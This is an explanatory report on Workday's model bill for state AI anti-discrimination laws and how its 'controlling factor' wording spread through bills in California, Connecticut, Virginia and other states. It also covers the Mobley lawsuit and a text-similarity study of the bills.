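# Workday and the State Bills on Algorithmic Discrimination

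## What did Workday propose to state legislators?

In 2023 and 2024, legislators in several US states introduced bills to prevent artificial intelligence from discriminating against people who seek jobs, loans, housing or health care. Congress had not acted, and the states had little law to copy. Workday, a large maker of human-resources software, offered them a model bill, a template that legislators in different states could adapt. Reporters and advocacy groups later found similar wording in bills in several states, and critics said the company had helped shape weak rules for its own products.

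Other organizations were circulating model bills too. *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, lists Workday's bill alongside one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation, and one from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil-rights organization.

### The company and the lawsuit against it

Workday was founded in 2005 and is based in Pleasanton, California. More than half of the Fortune 500 use its software. In a slide presentation, *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*, Workday policy manager Monica Laufer (2024) put the company's share of US job applications at nearly one in four, so a small change in how such software treats applicants can affect many people.

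In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in federal court in California. Mobley said that employers had rejected him for more than 100 jobs he sought through Workday's software, and that its AI tools screen out applicants by race, age and disability. His central theory is that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its tools and so is directly liable, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Judge Rita Lin let that theory proceed in July 2024. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide collective action, though Bloomberg Government noted in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) that plaintiffs have to meet only a low standard at that stage. Lin refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the case on June 22, 2026, and on July 6 the company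 lost a bid for an immediate appeal, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. Workday says the claims are false. In a Reuters story that ran in Claims Journal as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a spokesperson said the company's tools look only at job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else."

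That defense helps explain the company's interest in state legislation. A law covering every tool with some influence on hiring would plainly apply to Workday's products. Under a law limited to tools that control the decision, Workday and its customers could argue that the law did not apply because a recruiter made the decision. The lawsuit cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Workday says its policy work on AI began in 2019.

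### The terms the bills use

Suppose a retailer uses Workday's software to rank applicants for a warehouse job. Workday is the developer, the company that makes the AI system. The retailer is the deployer, the company that uses it to make decisions about people. Hiring is a consequential decision, meaning one that has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as a decision about a job, a loan, housing or health care.

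Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful or unjustified unequal treatment of a protected group, or an unequal effect on one, that results from the use of an automated system, whether or not anyone intends it. An example is hiring software that ranks older applicants lower without a good reason. Amazon built an experimental recruiting system on ten years of résumés, most from men, and abandoned it in 2015 after finding that it was excluding women.

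A legislature can ask companies to look for such problems themselves through an impact assessment, which is a written review of a system's purpose, data and discrimination risks. It can also require an independent audit, in which an outside party tests the system. It also has to decide who can enforce the law. A private right of action lets a harmed person sue. Without one, a public official such as the state attorney general enforces the law.

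Each bill needs a coverage test, wording that specifies how large a part an AI system must play in a decision for the bill to apply.

### The model bill, provision by provision

The cybersecurity news site The Record made Workday's draft public in March 2024, in *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. The copy was marked "confidential," although Workday had apparently shared it widely with state lawmakers and their aides. It has since been available on DocumentCloud, where journalists post source documents.

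The coverage test drew the most attention. The draft applied to an automated decision tool "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Coverage therefore depended on what the maker designed, sold or modified the tool to do, and that purpose had to be controlling the decision, which is much more than influencing it.

Workday had explained its reasons for such a line nine months earlier, in the policy paper *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023). The company argued that a tool that replaces human decisions is riskier than one that supports them, because it can make more decisions, and faster, without a person's judgment. Where "an informed human is in the loop," it said, that person stays in control of the final decision and accountable for it. The argument is reasonable, since a recruiter who reads every application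 with a score beside it is in a different position from one who sees only the 20 names at the top of a list. But the draft's usefulness depends on who decides which of these an employer is doing.

The draft called for impact assessments, which a developer or deployer may carry out itself, and did not require independent audits. Workday told The Record that impact assessments are a "tried and tested tool." In its policy paper, it argued that many organizations know how to do them because European data-protection law and several US state privacy laws already require them, and that they do not depend on technical standards that are still immature. It said auditing had no agreed criteria for AI tools and no binding professional standards for the auditors. Workday called audits promising in the medium and long term, so its objection in 2023 was to requiring them too early.

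The same coverage test determined whether employers had to notify applicants. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out that an employer could avoid telling workers about the tool by saying AI was not the controlling factor.

The draft gave harmed people no right to sue. Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues reported in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (2024) for the Associated Press that Workday argued private lawsuits would leave the decisions to judges, many of whom are not technology experts, and could produce inconsistent rules.

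Workday also wanted the law to assign separate duties to developers and deployers. In Laufer's slides, developers explain their tools to deployers, deployers notify the people affected, and both carry out impact assessments and run programs to manage risk. According to the slides, developers "don't make consequential decisions." The split has a practical basis, since a developer may not see its customers' data or know how they have configured the software. It is also close to Workday's position in court against Mobley, whose lawyers argue that a developer whose tool screens people out should be held responsible for the result alongside the employer.

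### The lobbying record

Some of Workday's contacts with legislators are on the public record because its staff testified at hearings. On October 25, 2023, Chandler Morse, then vice president for corporate affairs, told a committee of the Maryland General Assembly that the company was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. Morse urged the states to harmonize their bills around a common model so that the regulatory effort "doesn't collapse under its own weight." Fifty different definitions of the same tool would be expensive for a company with customers across the country. Maryland legislators had introduced no such bill by the following March.

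In December 2023, another Workday lobbyist, Jarrell Cook, testified at a hearing in Washington state alongside executives from Microsoft and Salesforce. Cook said the company had spoken with state and federal lawmakers and had also promoted its ideas abroad. Clyde Shavers, the Washington representative who sponsored that state's bill, told The Record that he had collaborated on it with Workday and other technology companies. On March 1, 2024, a second Workday executive presented the company's position to the multistate group of legislators that Connecticut Senator James Maroney had convened.

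Bills in Rhode Island and Illinois contained language close to Workday's draft, but a spokesperson said the company had not lobbied on AI governance in either state. Legislators borrow from one another, so the language could have reached those bills indirectly. Similar wording alone does not show that Workday lobbied the people who introduced a bill.

### California's two bills

California has the most complete written record. In 2023 Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, introduced AB 331, a bill to require developers and deployers to assess automated decision tools every year, notify the people affected and avoid algorithmic discrimination. Under the bill, if a tool alone made the decision, a person could ask for an alternative process where that was technically feasible.

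The bill already had the controlling-factor test eleven months before Workday's draft became public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331* (2023), a staff analysis for a hearing on April 11, 2023, the bill covered a tool "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to," make a consequential decision or be a controlling factor in one. The four registered supporters included a conference of the NAACP, the civil-rights organization, but not Workday. A coalition of nineteen business associations opposed the bill.

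Two months later, in its policy paper, Workday called AB 331 "a promising benchmark" and particularly praised its controlling-factor test. Workday may have taken the phrase from the California bill, or it may have suggested the phrase to Bauer-Kahan's office before the bill appeared. The dates fit either account, so it is unsafe to assume that every later use of the phrase originated with Workday.

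AB 331 also did not define "controlling factor." Committee staff took it to mean that the tool's output must ultimately determine the decision, so that a significantly different output would have led to a different result. Their example was a credit score that could outweigh everything else in a loan application. On that reading, the bill could well cover a ranking that determines which applicants a recruiter sees, even though the recruiter makes the final choice. Workday instead emphasized whether an informed person remained in control. An employer and a regulator could therefore have disagreed about whether the law covered the same software.

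AB 331 passed two policy committees and stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Bauer-Kahan came back on February 15, 2024, with AB 2930, a similar bill with weaker enforcement. The main changes, including those she proposed that April, were these:

| | AB 331 (April 2023) | AB 2930 as introduced (February 2024) | AB 2930 with the April 2024 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | Controlling factor | Controlling factor | Substantial factor |
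| Who could sue | Harmed individuals, from 2026 | Attorney general and local public attorneys | The same officials and the state Civil Rights Department |
| When the department received impact assessments | Within 60 days of completion | Within 7 days of a request | Within 7 days of a request |
| Whom the department could share them with | Other state bodies | No provision for sharing | Public prosecutors bringing a case |
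| How long companies kept them | Two years | Two years | Five years |

This time Workday was openly involved. In Bauer-Kahan's press release, Morse said of the new bill that the company was "pleased to have contributed to its development." Microsoft, which had taken no position on AB 331, also backed the bill. The Associated Press reported that Workday endorsed the proposal after the right to sue had been removed.

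The record does not show that Workday had the right to sue removed in exchange for its support. Eric He of Politico reported in *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (2024) that the business coalition opposing AB 331 had asked for the removal in its letter of April 2023. He also wrote that AB 2930 "once again" had Workday's support, which would mean that the company had backed AB 331 while it still let individuals sue. Workday's clause-by-clause contributions to the text are not public.

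The California Chamber of Commerce and most of the other business groups that took a position on AB 2930 opposed it. Under the bill, companies that failed to hand over an impact assessment faced fines of up to $10,000 a day, and algorithmic discrimination could cost $25,000 per violation, although a company had 45 days to fix a problem before officials could sue. Companies could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold an assessment from the Civil Rights Department. A rule like that might have mattered to Workday, which persuaded a magistrate judge in the Mobley case in 2026 that privilege protected some of its bias-testing data.

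The coverage test changed in April 2024, after several groups complained that "controlling" excluded tools that influence a decision without settling it. Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace the word with "substantial" throughout, but still wanted to exclude algorithms whose role was too minor to alter the outcome, according to *AB 2930* (2024), an analysis by the same committee, which Bauer-Kahan by then chaired. Another amendment made clear that the bill would not displace existing civil-rights remedies, so people like Mobley could have continued to sue under those laws. In a statement of support included in the analysis, Workday called the bill "a sensible way forward" and said a "wait and see" approach to AI policy was unworkable. Workday presumably wrote that about the February version, which still had the controlling-factor test.

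AB 2930 never became law. Legislators were still amending it as the session ended in the last days of August 2024, and they introduced a successor, AB 1018, in 2025. According to *California Introduces Another AI Anti-Discrimination Bill* (2025), by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, AB 1018 would require employers to let applicants opt out of automated decisions in certain cases and to disclose whether a person reviews an AI-driven decision before it becomes final.

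Workday's emphasis seems to have shifted a little over the same period. Laufer's slides from August 2024 still recommended impact assessments and harmonized state rules but did not mention a controlling factor. Workday was also more guarded about the automated-decision rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in 2025 than it had been about AB 2930. In its comments on the agency's drafts, the company noted that several stakeholders thought the rules might exceed the agency's legal authority.

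## How did the wording travel, and how far did it spread?

Workday's wording appeared even in Rhode Island and Illinois, where the company said it had not lobbied on AI. The wording may have spread through a network that legislators built themselves, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Maroney chairs the group, in which Democrats and Republicans from different states compare ideas for AI laws.

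### The working group

Maroney described plans for the group in May 2023, and more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. By October 2024 the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states.

Maroney had already used this method for privacy law. The senator was the lead sponsor of a Connecticut data-privacy law that many other states copied, partly through the same network, The Record reported. Maroney told Pluribus News that lawmakers had heard "loud and clear" that technology companies disliked a patchwork of state laws. By talking early, legislators could agree on concepts and common definitions, then adapt the rest to their own states. Shared definitions were one of the group's aims, so the presence of the same definition in several states is weak evidence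 of who first wrote it.

An 11-member steering committee chose the topics. Besides Maroney, it included Senator Robert Rodriguez of Colorado, Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia, Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and an official of the California Privacy Protection Agency. Three of its ten legislators, including Capriglione, were Republicans.

Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke, and closed sessions, which only lawmakers and their staff attended. Participants in both open and closed sessions agreed not to share details of the conversation or who had said what, according to *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, a question-and-answer page by Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that ran the meetings. That makes it hard to judge how Workday's presentation on March 1, 2024, affected the legislators who heard it.

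The presentation came too late to explain the six state bills in which The Record found Workday's language, because legislators had introduced all six between January 8 and February 15. California's AB 331 already had the controlling-factor phrase in April 2023, five months before the working group first met. The group could still have helped spread the phrase during the autumn and winter of 2023, but there is better evidence for more direct routes. Maroney told The Record that Workday executives had sent over their model bill and that he had considered their ideas. Clyde Shavers, the Washington sponsor who collaborated with Workday, had also spoken to a California legislator, evidently Bauer-Kahan, about that state's bill.

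Critics of Workday's approach later addressed the group too. In January 2025 Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy advocacy organization, spoke about bills in Connecticut and Texas at the group's request. Williams urged lawmakers to ban algorithmic discrimination, write broad definitions without loopholes and include a private right of action, according to EPIC (2025). The Consumer Federation of America made similar points about the two bills and a framework for other states, according to its *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers*. Both organizations commented on texts that legislators had already drafted, while Workday had offered legislators a text to start from, which is probably a better way to influence definitions.

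The group did not endorse model bills, but its members could write them. In a December 2024 open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, 62 legislators from 32 states said they would release draft models by early January and collect comments, and that a model by some members did not imply endorsement by the others. Bauer-Kahan, Shavers and Maroney all signed, so the sponsors of the California, Washington and Connecticut bills were in the same network by then.

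### The group's convenors

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington, D.C., ran the meetings and helped the steering committee find speakers. It formally announced the group only in October 2024, after the first round of bills, and described itself in the announcement as a "neutral convenor" of an initiative led by lawmakers (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

The claim of neutrality deserves a close look. Companies and other private donors supply over 90% of the think tank's money, by its own account. Maroney joined the leadership council of its Center for Artificial Intelligence in June 2024, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024). Workday "actively endorsed" the working group's efforts, according to an article excerpted in R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received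 federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, but that doesn't mean Workday wrote the members' bills. The think tank also said that its corporate members dealt with the working group only when the steering committee invited one of them to speak.

Pressure from opponents of state AI regulation ended the arrangement. On January 24, 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, publicly challenged Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum, over its part in promoting the bills. Polonetsky announced the forum's withdrawal on February 25, saying that misperceptions about the group could damage the forum's nonpartisan reputation.

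Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum that spring. In the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Cruz accused the think tank of using federal grants to push "left-wing AI laws" and asked how it had spent money from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The committee's statement called the think tank "a key player" in creating Capriglione's Texas bill. Polonetsky had already denied both charges. The Future of Privacy Forum said the grants did not fund the working group and that it had played no role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had developed with the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation.

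Cruz pointed out that steering-committee members had introduced bills on subjects the think tank cared about. The senator also noted that the think tank had rewritten an old press release about the grants, removing the Biden White House's AI executive order from the title and references to equity from the text. Neither fact shows that the think tank drafted a bill. Cruz thought the bills regulated companies too heavily, which was the opposite of the complaint that labor and civil-rights advocates made about Workday.

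The working group continued without the think tank. In May 2025 its members were preparing a letter opposing a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). After the Senate dropped the ban on July 1, Representative Monique Priestley of Vermont said the group would discuss its formal structure, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

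Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy now convenes state legislators on AI, but it does not seem to have taken over this working group. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) announced an "inaugural" forum for September 26, 2025, with its own steering committee of legislators, and did not mention the working group. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* also called the forum a new group. Some legislators may well belong to both.

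### Three counts of similar bills

Three organizations have published lists or counts of bills that resemble Workday's draft, and they disagree about which states belong.

The Record compared the draft with bills that legislators had introduced by March 2024 and found language closely resembling central parts of the draft in six states: Washington, New York, Rhode Island, Connecticut, Illinois and California. The controlling-factor line appeared in at least six states' bills with very slight differences. A journalist compared the provisions that mattered most and did not require a bill to share a fixed amount of text with the draft.

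The longest list is in *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, by the Communications Workers of America, a labor union. Its section on bad legislation lists 11 states with "Workday Bills," crediting an October 1, 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. The list includes no bill numbers or criteria for inclusion. Virginia's entry must refer to something earlier than HB 2094, the Virginia bill that attracted the most attention, because the presentation came before that bill.

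The Colorado entry is odder because, elsewhere in the same document, CWA recommends Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, as an example of pro-worker legislation. Unless the list refers to some other Colorado bill, the union put one law in both its good and its bad category. Both classifications could be right, since a bill can borrow from Workday's draft and still include notice and enforcement provisions that a union likes. The label "Workday bill" is therefore a poor guide to what a particular bill requires.

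The third count is the only one with a published method. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared Workday's draft with 1,804 bills by computer. It found nine close matches in six states: three in Illinois, two in California, and one each in New York, Washington, Oklahoma and Rhode Island. Legislators introduced three of the nine in 2023, five in 2024 and one in early 2025.

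| States | The Record, March 2024 | List cited by CWA, October 2024 | Pham and colleagues, bills to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island, Washington | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connecticut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oklahoma | No | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado, Georgia, Vermont, Virginia | No | Yes | No |

### How the computer comparison worked

Pham and colleagues collected bills from a public database of state and federal legislation. The bills were introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 and contained terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system." The researchers excluded bills that mentioned the subject only in passing, budget bills, and Puerto Rico's bills, which are generally in Spanish. This left 1,804 bills, of which 1,564 were state and 240 were federal. They used only the most recent version of each.

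They then shortened the 245 bills that ran to more than 5,000 words. From each, they kept the first 1,000 characters and the passages around the AI terms, from 1,000 characters before each term to 2,000 characters after it. On average, they kept 23% of a long bill's words.

Next, the software split the bills and Workday's draft into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. For each remaining sentence of the draft, it found the closest match in each bill and gave that match a similarity score. The score depends on how many characters need to be inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other, relative to their combined length.

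Workday's draft includes the clause "specifically modified to be the controlling factor in making a consequential decision." If a legislator changed "the controlling factor" to "a substantial factor" and left the rest alone, the change would take 20 insertions and deletions. The two clauses have 168 characters between them, so the basic score would be 1 − 20/168, or 88%. The researchers used a variant, the partial ratio, which compares the shorter text with the most similar stretch of the longer one, so a clause copied into a long legal sentence can still score highly. The partial ratio for this pair is about 87%.

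A sentence matched if it scored at least 80%, and a bill counted as highly similar if it matched at least ten of the draft's sentences. The clause above would easily match, yet the change from "controlling" to "substantial", which critics won in California in April 2024, could bring many more hiring tools under a law. The method measures shared wording, and texts with similar wording can have very different legal effects.

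### Why the counts differ

The sources' most important disagreement is over Connecticut. The Record reported that key language in Maroney's bill, SB 2, matched the draft nearly verbatim, while Pham and colleagues found that the bill fell short of their threshold of ten matches. Both can be right, because a bill can copy the controlling-factor sentence and a few others without reaching that threshold.

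The two comparisons may also have used different texts. Maroney was still refining SB 2 when The Record wrote about it, and the later study used only the latest version, so it would have missed any of Workday's wording that legislators had since removed. The researchers also shortened the long bills, which could have cut some matching sentences. It is unclear which of these explanations accounts for the result.

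Workday may have influenced SB 2 even though the bill's similarity score fell below the threshold. Maroney's statement that he received the model bill and considered its ideas is more direct evidence than a similarity score.

Through a systematic search, Pham and colleagues found an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not named, HB 3835, a 2024 bill called the Ethical Artificial Intelligence Act. The 11-state list is the only source for a Workday bill in Colorado, Georgia, Vermont and Virginia, and it is hard to check because it gives no bill numbers. These states may have had bills that borrowed a few important provisions, or earlier versions that legislators later rewrote.

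The ACLU had taken a side in the debate. Cody Venzke, one of its lawyers, had criticized Workday's model in The Record because it gave workers no right to sue, and the organization had endorsed a federal bill based closely on the rival model from the Lawyers' Committee. But the study does not look like an attempt to exaggerate Workday's reach. The researchers applied the same threshold to all three model bills they examined, and their result removed Connecticut from the list of matches. The Lawyers' Committee model had twelve matches to Workday's nine, but five of the twelve were in Congress, so Workday's draft led among state bills, nine to seven.

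The nine bills would be about 3% of the 288 state bills that Pham and colleagues classified as consumer protection and regulation of AI systems, the category where bills like Workday's belong. Most state bills in this area did not reproduce the company's draft at length.

The matches also do not show who copied whom. Pham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not explain the three matching bills from 2023, because they did not know when Workday had shared its text with legislators. Some of those bills might have influenced Workday's draft, as AB 331 may have, or Workday might already have been circulating the draft privately.

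The drop to a single match in early 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed. But legislators also had a newer text to copy by then. Maroney's 2024 bill failed in Connecticut but became the model for Colorado's law, and Pluribus News reported that several states were expected to follow Colorado in 2025. Bills based on that law could have kept some of Workday's ideas without repeating ten of its sentences.

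## What did the Connecticut and Virginia bills say, and what became of them?

Connecticut legislators rewrote Maroney's bill, SB 2, three times between February and April 2024. They removed the controlling-factor test only in the last rewrite, so how closely the bill resembles Workday's draft depends on the version.

### The changing text of Connecticut's SB 2

The Connecticut bill reached the Senate on February 7, and the General Law Committee drafted a full text two weeks later. That text, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024), defined an "automated decision tool" as AI "specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make, or be a controlling factor" in a consequential decision.

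The phrase in Maroney's bill is close to Workday's but closer to the one in California's AB 331. Maroney's bill and AB 331 both covered tools built either to make a decision or to be "a" controlling factor in one. Workday's draft mentioned only "the" controlling factor, which suggests a single input that outweighs all the others. Maroney told The Record that he had considered the ideas in Workday's model bill, but he could have taken this sentence from AB 331, which had been public for at least ten months.

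The February draft placed most of its duties on companies that made or used "high-risk" systems, but it defined algorithmic discrimination as something caused by automated decision tools, a separate category. A vendor could therefore have argued that ranking software it had never marketed for controlling decisions could not cause algorithmic discrimination as the bill defined it, even if an employer let the ranking determine whom to hire.

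Later versions dropped the separate term and relied on the high-risk category alone. Its definition changed like this:

| Version of SB 2 | What made an AI system high-risk |
|---|---|
| Committee draft, February 21 | "when deployed, makes, or is a controlling factor in making," a consequential decision |
| Substitute printed April 23 | "specifically developed and marketed, or intentionally and substantially modified," to make the decision or be a controlling factor in it |
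| Bill the Senate passed, April 24 | "when deployed, makes, or is a substantial factor in making," a consequential decision |

The text that the Connecticut General Assembly printed on April 23 lacked an amendment that the Senate had adopted on April 17, so it was apparently the committee's March substitute. It was closer to Workday's draft than the February text was in one respect, because coverage now depended directly on what the developer had built and marketed the system to do.

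By the time of the vote, the Senate had removed both the marketing condition and the word "controlling." After the April 17 amendment, the Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) still described a controlling-factor test in *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024). CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) quoted the substantial-factor test in the bill that passed a week later. The change probably came in a second floor amendment, which the Senate adopted on April 24, according to FastDemocracy's bill history, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Bauer-Kahan replaced the same word in California that month. The late rewrite may help explain why The Record found a close match in March 2024 and a later computer comparison of final texts did not.

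Within about a week, the Senate broadened the bill's coverage test and narrowed the means of enforcing it. The committee's March version would have let people take complaints to the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, a route CBIA called a "back-door private right of action." The April 17 amendment removed that route and left enforcement to the attorney general.

The Senate's bill gave individuals more rights than the February draft had. A rejected applicant would have received an explanation and a chance to correct the data, and could have appealed to a person where that was technically feasible. Companies would have had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those that followed the steps listed in the bill would have had a rebuttable presumption in their favor, so the state would have had to prove that they had not used reasonable care. Until June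 30, 2026, companies would also have had 60 days to fix a violation, according to *Setting the Stage*, a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The governor's objections

The Senate passed SB 2 by 24 to 12, with every Republican opposed. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, thought the bill was premature and could hurt the state's technology sector. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), Lamont preferred to leave the subject to a federal or multistate effort. Maroney was already chairing a multistate group, but it could not make rules binding on its members' states.

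House Speaker Matt Ritter had warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call a vote unless the bill addressed the administration's concerns. After the Senate acted, Ritter said the governor's office would have to state plainly that it would veto the bill. The House never voted on it.

Microsoft and IBM supported SB 2, and Maroney said Google had gone from opposing the bill to being neutral. Maroney was in contact with Workday, but that does not show that the company endorsed the version the Senate passed, which no longer had the test Workday had publicly favored.

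The old wording was still in use after the bill died. In December 2024 the Connecticut General Assembly's research office published a two-page guide, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). Its glossary still defined a high-risk system as one that makes or is "a controlling factor" in a consequential decision, eight months after the Senate had dropped the phrase.

### The 2025 bill

Maroney tried again in 2025 with a new SB 2. The committee's text covered systems intended, when deployed, to make a consequential decision or be "a substantial factor" in one (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025). Companies would have had to assess their systems for discrimination, keep a plan for reducing the risk, and explain adverse decisions to the people affected.

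Lamont's administration remained opposed. Daniel O'Keefe, the commissioner for economic development, told the committee that the new anti-discrimination provisions were unnecessary and that companies might leave the state rather than comply. He favored building on existing law and working with neighboring states. His testimony appears in the committee's report on the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

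The Senate cut the bill heavily before passing it on May 14. CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) reported that a bipartisan amendment removed many of the provisions on developers and deployers. The main provisions left were disclosure duties: companies would have to tell consumers when they were interacting with AI, and deployers of high-risk systems would have to let people correct their information and appeal adverse decisions, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

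The smaller bill had a broad coverage test. The amendment published by the Connecticut General Assembly defined a substantial factor as one that "assists in making" a decision, which would plausibly include a score that a recruiter consults among other things. The cuts won Republican support. Senator John Kissel, who in 2024 had warned against turning Connecticut into a "nanny state," was among the amendment's sponsors. Lamont still threatened a veto, so the House again did not take up the bill.

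### What Connecticut finally enacted

In 2026 Maroney gave up on a general law about consequential decisions and concentrated on employment. The new bill, SB 5, also dealt with companion chatbots, children's use of social media and workforce training. According to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), Lamont, Maroney and Attorney General William Tong wrote the bill together. The House passed it by 131 votes to 17 on May 1. Lamont signed it on May 27, according to the official history of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). He announced the signing on June 2.

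The employment provisions cover technology whose output is a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The enacted text defines a substantial factor as one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of the decision, and gives rankings, scores and recommendations as examples. A recruiter's involvement does not by itself exempt a tool from the law. According to the Connecticut General Assembly committee's summary of testimony, an industry group, the New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association, had asked for the provisions to cover only decisions that no person oversees, but legislators did not add that limit.

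An employer could still argue that its recruiter would have chosen the same people without the ranking, so the software did not meaningfully alter the outcome. Outsiders would find that hard to check, particularly since SB 5's employment provisions do not require an impact assessment.

From October 1, 2027, an employer using such a tool must give an applicant written notice before making the decision. The notice must include:

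- the tool's purpose and trade name
- the kinds of personal data it will analyze, and their sources
- how the tool will assess those data in reaching a decision
- contact information for the employer

The requirement to name the product could matter to people in Derek Mobley's position, who may otherwise have to work out whose software an employer used. Employers must also tell people when they are interacting with the technology, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

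Developers must give employers the information they need for these notices, but only if someone advertised, configured, sold or licensed the tool to "materially influence" an employment decision. Material influence is a much lower standard than control. The model bill also considered how a company marketed its tool, but SB 5 uses marketing more narrowly, to help decide when a developer must provide information. A developer may also agree by contract to take over the employer's notice duties.

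SB 5 also amends the state's existing employment-discrimination law. Since October 1, 2026, an employer's use of an automated tool has not been a defense to a discrimination complaint. A court or the human-rights commission may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, including how recent and thorough the tests were and what the employer did about the results.

These two parts are enforced differently. Only the attorney general can act on a missing or inadequate notice, and the law creates no private right of action for notice violations. People can still complain of discrimination under the older law. For notice violations through December 31, 2027, the attorney general may first give a company 60 days to fix them. The notice duties begin in October 2027, so this option covers only the first three months of violations.

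Legislators also dropped a requirement that employers give a "high-level statement" explaining an adverse decision. Maroney said they did so at the request of the governor's office, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*. Applicants will therefore learn that software played a part in the decision, but not necessarily why the employer rejected them. Maroney's remark about considering Workday's ideas concerned the 2024 bill, so it is not evidence that the company helped shape this one.

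### Colorado's law

Colorado enacted the one comprehensive law from this family of bills, SB 24-205, in May 2024. Connecticut's legislative researchers called it similar to their own state's SB 2 of that year. As enacted, the Colorado law covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. It defined a substantial factor as one that assists in making the decision, can alter its outcome and comes from an AI system. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a deployer's use of a system could make it high-risk regardless of what the developer had intended. The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026.

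### Virginia's "principal basis" test

Delegate Michelle Maldonado's HB 2094 came closest to making Virginia the second state with such a law. The legislature passed it on February 20, 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025). The bill followed Colorado's general design and used the same term, "substantial factor," but defined it differently.

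The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), defines a substantial factor in three parts. The second and third, which are essentially Colorado's, require that the factor be capable of altering the outcome and that it come from an AI system. The first requires that the factor "uses the principal basis for making" the decision, where Colorado's requires that it "assists in making" the decision. Virginia's phrase is clumsy, perhaps because someone fitted a new condition into an existing sentence.

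Under the bill, an AI system's output was the "principal basis" for a decision if a company relied on it without (i) people reviewing, overseeing or taking part in the decision "or (ii) meaningful consideration by a human." The "or" is ambiguous. If both kinds of human participation had to be missing, any human involvement would take the system outside the bill. If the absence of either was enough, a person would have to give the output real thought to take the system outside the bill.

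The retailer hiring for its warehouse shows the difference:

| How the retailer uses the ranking | If any human involvement is enough to escape coverage | If only meaningful consideration is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects low-ranked applicants automatically | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter approves the software's list without reading the applications | Not covered | Covered |
| Recruiter reads every application and weighs the ranking | Not covered | Not covered |

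Under the bill, courts were to read consumer protections broadly and exemptions narrowly, which favors the second interpretation. Lawyers who advise companies leaned toward the first. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* described covered systems as operating "without human oversight." Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, wrote that the bill's wording "significantly narrows the legislation's scope compared to Colorado's approach."

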